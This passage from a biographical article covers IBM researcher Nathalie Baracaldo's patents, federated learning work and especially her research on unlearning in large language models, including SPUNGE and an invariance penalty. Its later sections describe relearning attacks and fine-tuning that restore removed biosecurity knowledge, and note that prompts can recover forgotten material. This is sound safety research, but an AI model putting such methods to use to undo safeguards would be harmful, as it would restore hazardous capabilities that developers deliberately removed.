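She also worked with Xu on vertical federated learning, which HybridAlpha hadn't covered. In this setting, the parties hold different information about the same people. A bank might know a customer's income, while a shop knows what the customer buys. In February 2023, Xu, Baracaldo, Zhou, Anwar and Ludwig received a patent on a private method for vertical federated learning.

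### Honors, patents and professional service

Baracaldo became an IBM Master Inventor in 2020. IBM chooses Master Inventors for their own inventions over the previous three years and for helping others with intellectual property, according to *Recognition and Awards* by Yunyao Li, who also held the title. In 2021, Baracaldo received a Corporate Technical Recognition for her part in IBM's Trusted AI initiative. The University of Pittsburgh describes the award as one of the company's highest honors for technical work.

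The university also credits her with "multiple best paper awards" but doesn't name the papers. She received one of these awards in July 2018 for her work on poisoning in networks of connected devices.

Her patent total depends on which spellings of her name a database groups together. Patent Leaderboard lists 29 US patents under "Nathalie Baracaldo Angel". Her six patents on encrypted storage appear separately under "Nathalie Baracaldo", and three more on Ludwig's page list her as "Baracaldo-Angel". If those three aren't among the 29, the total is 38.

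The number of distinct inventions is smaller, because one invention can lead to several patents. Patent Leaderboard's list for 2020 contains eight of her patents, three of which share the title *Bot-based data collection for detecting phone solicitations*. Five of the eight concern fraud or unwanted calls, and one is for a smoke detector carried by a drone. None is specifically about federated learning. The patent on the hybrid method followed in October 2021.

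In June 2022 Baracaldo gave a keynote on federated learning at SACMAT, the access control conference where she had presented her doctoral work a decade earlier. CSAuthors also lists a 2021 conference tutorial and her contribution to the introduction of a 2020 journal issue on privacy in information systems. She co-wrote the overview papers for two federated learning workshops, FedGraph (2022) and FedKDD (2024).

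### Federated learning after foundation models

One reason to use federated learning is that a party may have too little data to train a good model alone. This reason is weaker with foundation models, large models that users can adapt to many tasks, because adapting one takes far less data than training a new model. Baracaldo discussed this problem in a talk, *Is Federated Learning Still Alive in the Foundation Model Era?* (2024), published as a one-page abstract.

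Her answer is yes, at least for tasks where a suitable foundation model is hard or impossible to find. She describes a case in which several parties hold different parts of the private data, and the party with the training labels has no other information. No party could train a model alone. Privacy rules may also prevent them from cleaning the data, and she argues it isn't clear how a foundation model would help.

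The organizers of a December 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, made a stronger claim than Baracaldo's. They argued that foundation models make federated learning more important, because it could let developers train such models while protecting sensitive data. Baracaldo's claim is easier to defend, since it requires only that some private datasets remain inaccessible to existing foundation models. She also thought people often overlooked the need to remove the influence of particular data after training, in both federated and foundation models.

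## Unlearning in language models and her present role, 2022 to 2026

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Baracaldo came to the subject through federated learning. In 2022 she worked with Anisa Halimi and others on federated unlearning, which removes one party's contribution from a jointly trained model. Hospitals that train a model together might need this when one leaves and withdraws its data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe an earlier method, FedEraser, which stores each party's past updates and adjusts them to rebuild the model without the party that left.

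Her later papers on unlearning deal with large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Why deletion is hard

Each example used to train a neural network slightly changes parameters that many other examples also change. Nobody can point to the part of the model that came from one document and delete it, as an administrator can delete one row of a database and leave the others alone.

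The surest remedy is to remove the document from the training data and retrain the model. Researchers judge other methods against this one, but it requires the whole training set. For a large language model, it also takes months and costs millions of dollars, according to IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*. Another option is to divide the data in advance and train a separate model on each part, so that a deletion affects only one model. Lizzo and Heck consider this rarely practical for language models because it needs a special training process from the start and much more storage.

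Most methods therefore continue training the existing model with a new goal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, a paper that Baracaldo co-wrote, give the usual form:

minimize: forget loss(θ; forget set) + γ × retain loss(θ; retain set)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is data on which the model should perform as well as before. The forget loss falls as the model forgets, the retain loss rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, and γ is the weight on the retain loss. In an invented example, a change to the model lowers the forget loss from 3.0 to 1.0 but raises the retain loss from 0.5 to 1.5. With γ = 1, the total falls from 3.5 to 2.5, so the change is an improvement. With γ = 3, the total rises from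 4.5 to 5.5 because the weighted increase in retain loss is larger than the drop in forget loss.

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Two of them matter for Baracaldo's work. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and makes the model less likely to produce them. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations instead. For each token *t* (a word or part of a word), let *h(t)* be the activations at a chosen layer and *h₀(t)* the activations in the original model. RMU averages these two quantities over the tokens in each set:

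forget loss = ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The vector *u* is random and *c* sets its size, so training pushes the activations for unwanted text toward noise. The retain loss keeps the activations for other text where they were.

### What the field had neglected

Baracaldo often writes on this subject with Sijia Liu, an associate professor at Michigan State University who is also affiliated with IBM Research, according to Liu's slides *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the existing work and pointed out what that work had overlooked. Baracaldo was one of its 14 authors, who came from IBM, ByteDance and five universities. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in 2025.

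One complaint was that researchers seldom defined exactly what a model should forget. An earlier project had tried to remove Harry Potter from a model, including what it had learned from blog posts and news articles, which goes well beyond deleting the text of the books. Liu and colleagues write that removing the influence of particular data often matters most for intellectual property, while removing a capability is more useful for safety. The boundary is also hard to draw, because a fact the model should forget may follow from facts it should keep.

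They also wanted researchers to study data and model together to find which training data leads to an unwanted output and which parts of the network produce it. Jinghan Jia, Baracaldo, Liu and others took up this question in *WAGLE* (2024), which estimates how much individual parameters matter for the forget and retain sets and uses those estimates to guide unlearning.

The third gap was in testing. The review's summary of earlier studies lists a 2022 method with no check that the model had forgotten anything, and a 2023 method for reducing gender and profession bias with no check of what else the model had lost. Liu and colleagues called for adversarial tests, in which someone tries to recover what the model was meant to forget. Other researchers had already recovered such information with carefully worded prompts or a little extra training.

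Researchers haven't agreed on how to define unlearning. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that researchers use one word for two distinct problems and asks them to state which one they mean. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists definition, evaluation and practical use among the field's fundamental challenges.

### SPUNGE: split, unlearn, merge

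Most unlearning methods treat the forget set as a single pile of data. Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, suggested using information about its contents. Baracaldo was the fourth of the paper's five authors. Their framework, SPUNGE, works with any unlearning method and has three steps:

1. Split the forget set by some attribute, such as the group of people that a toxic sentence attacks.
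2. Starting from the original model each time, unlearn each part separately. This gives one unlearned model per part.
3. Merge these models into one.

For the second step, the team used either RMU or task vector negation. The latter first does the opposite of what is wanted, by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on toxic text. It records how each parameter changed and then applies the reverse change to the original:

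θ(unlearned) = θ(original) − λ × [θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)]

The team set λ to 1 and merged the models with TIES, a published method that keeps only the largest changes in each model and resolves disagreements over whether to raise or lower a parameter. If three unlearned models had changed one parameter by −0.6, −0.4 and +0.3 (invented numbers), the sum would be negative, so TIES would drop the positive change and average the other two, giving −0.5. A plain average would weaken the change to −0.23.

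In the toxicity experiment, the attribute was the group that the toxic text targeted. The team chose five groups from the ToxiGen dataset: Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities. After unlearning, they had the model complete toxic and harmless prompts and used a classifier to count the toxic completions.

A second experiment concerned hazardous knowledge. The team split the forget set into biology papers and cybersecurity texts, and tested the model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to weapons and cyberattacks. The table's figures are percentages, and lower is better.

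| Test | Model and unlearning method | Original model | Method alone | With SPUNGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | Zephyr-7b-beta, RMU | 20.48 | 14.61 | 9.89 |
| Toxic completions | Zephyr-7b-beta, task vector negation | 20.48 | 5.65 | 3.88 |
| Toxic completions | Llama2-7b, task vector negation | 15.95 | 4.26 | 2.96 |
| Biosecurity questions answered correctly | Zephyr-7b-beta, RMU | 63.55 | 31.26 | 27.57 |
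| Cybersecurity questions answered correctly | Zephyr-7b-beta, RMU | 43.63 | 27.62 | 26.47 |

SPUNGE improved every unlearning result, though usually by less than the underlying method had. On Llama2-7b, task vector negation reduced toxicity by 11.7 percentage points, and SPUNGE reduced it by another 1.3. Both hazardous-knowledge scores ended close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.15 percent to 56.48 with RMU and 55.83 with SPUNGE.

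It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the choice of attribute. Kadhe and colleagues compared SPUNGE with unlearning the whole set at once, but not with a random split. They also changed the training settings, because the parts were smaller than the whole. For task vector negation on Zephyr, the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was five times higher with SPUNGE.

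After unlearning, Llama2-7b's average across ten general tests fell only from 56.29 to 55.72 percent, but its score on grade-school math problems dropped from 15.01 to 9.47. Most of that damage came from task vector negation. With that method alone, the model scored 8.11.

### The 224-second result

IBM's article on unlearning reports that Baracaldo's team reduced a Llama model's toxicity from 15.4 to 4.8 percent in 224 seconds, without affecting its accuracy on other tasks. The article doesn't name the unlearning method or the version of Llama, and it introduces SPUNGE separately, several paragraphs later.

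The closest published match to IBM's result is an additional SPUNGE experiment on Llama2-7b. Kadhe and colleagues split the forget set into explicit toxicity, such as slurs, and implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes. SPUNGE reduced toxicity from 15.95 to 4.81 percent, while task vector negation alone reduced it to 8.42 percent. The final SPUNGE figure matches IBM's after rounding, but the starting figure doesn't, and the team reported no running time, so the source of IBM's result remains unconfirmed.

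If it did come from this experiment, the claim about other tasks would be too strong. The average over the ten tests fell by about one point, to 55.23 percent, but the math score fell from 15.01 to 4.16.

### Making the forgetting last

Companies often fine-tune a language model for their own purposes after someone else has trained it. This can undo unlearning, even when the new training data has nothing to do with the forgotten material. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a penalty to the usual objective:

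minimize: unlearning loss(θ) + λ × [slope of the loss on an ordinary task]²

The ordinary task can be grade-school math. To find the slope, the program multiplies the model's output by a number *w* and calculates how fast the loss on the math problems changes as *w* moves away from 1. If the slope is zero, slightly rescaling the output wouldn't help with the math. The idea, from earlier work on "invariant" models, is that ordinary training will then disturb the unlearned model less. The penalty is a simplification because it only checks the effect of rescaling the output, while fine-tuning can alter every parameter.

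The team unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7b-beta and then fine-tuned the model on six unrelated tasks, one at a time, including math, news classification and judging the sentiment of film reviews. In a harsher test, called a relearning attack, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on 60 examples from the forget set. The table gives forget quality, which is 1 minus the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model answered correctly. The fine-tuning figures are averages over the six tasks, each measured at three points during training.

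| Method | Before further training | During unrelated fine-tuning | After relearning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RMU with invariance | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| NPO with invariance | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Unrelated fine-tuning undid most of RMU's effect, but very little of it when the penalty was added. The penalty also protected against fine-tuning on tasks it hadn't used, and a penalty based on three tasks worked no better than one based on math alone. Wang and colleagues also compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the parameters. With NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the movement (a cosine of −0.41, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions). With the penalty, the two directions were nearly perpendicular (0.09).

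The method has limited resistance to the relearning attack, in which sixty examples lowered its forget quality from 0.68 to 0.54. Sharpness-aware minimization, a competing technique designed to resist such attacks, fell only from 0.66 to 0.60.

Knowledge was also harder to suppress than exact wording. In a test on BBC news articles, fine-tuning an NPO model on a commonsense task raised its score for reproducing the text from 2.53 to 57.27, close to the original 58.40. With the penalty, the score stayed at 0, but the model still scored 48.68 on questions about what the articles said, against 64.96 for NPO.

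The extra protection adds computing time. On Llama-3-8B, a newer model, NPO took 15 minutes, while the version with the penalty took 118 minutes. A rival method that offered equal protection took more than five days.

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (February 2026), McKinney, Thudi and colleagues reported that none of the unlearning methods they tested on Zephyr-7b-beta withstood fine-tuning. The methods were RMU, ELM and their own, K-FADE. After 200 training steps, the model had regained nearly all its performance on the biosecurity questions. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was enough to restore the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE was more resistant to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, but not to fine-tuning on related biology papers.

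This fine-tuning test didn't include the invariance method, so the result doesn't refute it. RMU alone was fragile in both studies. McKinney and colleagues' test on harmless biology papers suggests a case that Wang and colleagues should have tried. None of the six tasks Wang and colleagues used involved biology, and a company could easily fine-tune a model on such papers without intending to restore anything dangerous.

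McKinney and colleagues also propose a workaround in which a provider saves the parameter changes made by unlearning and adds them again after fine-tuning. This recovered some of the forgetting, most of all with K-FADE, but it works only if the provider still controls the model. A company that has released a model for anyone to download can't make users reapply the changes. Durable forgetting matters most for these open models, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.54 after 60 examples is a serious weakness there.

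Baracaldo, Wang, Liu and others also worked in 2025 on unlearning for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Material meant to be unlearned can remain in those steps even when it no longer appears in the answer, so the method has to remove it from both.

### Public statements on AI security

In February 2023, Baracaldo returned to the University of Pittsburgh to give a lecture called "Can We Make AI Foundation Models Secure, Private and Trustworthy?" Beresheim (2023), in *Dean's Spotlight Lecture Series Welcomes Back IS Alumna*, reports that she argued an application is secure only if the whole machine learning pipeline behind it is secure. She questioned whether foundation models were robust enough against attackers and against training data that skews their answers. She also said companies often hesitate to explain how they train their models for fear of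 revealing trade secrets or harming their reputation. She praised the models for learning from unlabeled data but insisted that developers still needed to be accountable for them.

In IBM's undated article, she said that unlearning methods were "still in their infancy" and didn't yet scale well. She valued unlearning as an addition to existing safeguards, since developers can keep filtering their training data and also "patch" a model when something goes wrong. The article mentions SPUNGE, so it must be from June 2024 or later. She discussed unlearning again in an episode of an IBM podcast, *OpenAI o1 preview, Agentforce, AI in fantasy football, and machine unlearning*, from around the release of OpenAI's o1-preview model in September 2024.

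Later work supports her caution. In January 2026, Lizzo and Heck still listed efficiency at scale, formal guarantees and resistance to relearning as open problems. Guarantees matter especially for privacy law. IBM's article suggests that unlearning could help companies respect the European right to be forgotten, but a low score on a test doesn't prove that a person's data no longer influences the model. McKinney and colleagues say that their method provides no such guarantee and isn't meant for cases where people withdraw their data.

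She does not say in any of these statements whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Several of her papers use biosecurity questions as a test, and *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* lists bioweapons as a possible misuse of language models. That explains why her team studied the problem, but it is little evidence of how likely she thinks such an outcome is.

### Present role

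In 2025, IBM's directory listed Baracaldo as a manager and senior research scientist. The most recent listing, in the program for an International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) conference in Seattle, is IAPP's *Learning About Unlearning* (2026), which lists her as a Senior Research Scientist and Master Inventor at IBM Research. Her session was scheduled for October 9, 2026, with Dylan Gilbert of the IAPP, Jevan Hutson of the University of Washington School of Law and the privacy specialist Katharine Jarmul. Its listed topics were data deletion rights, copyright and algorithmic disgorgement, a legal remedy that forces a company to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

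The shorter title doesn't show that she has given up the manager's post. IBM's own article on unlearning also gives her title only as Senior Research Scientist, and conference programs often leave out part of a speaker's title.
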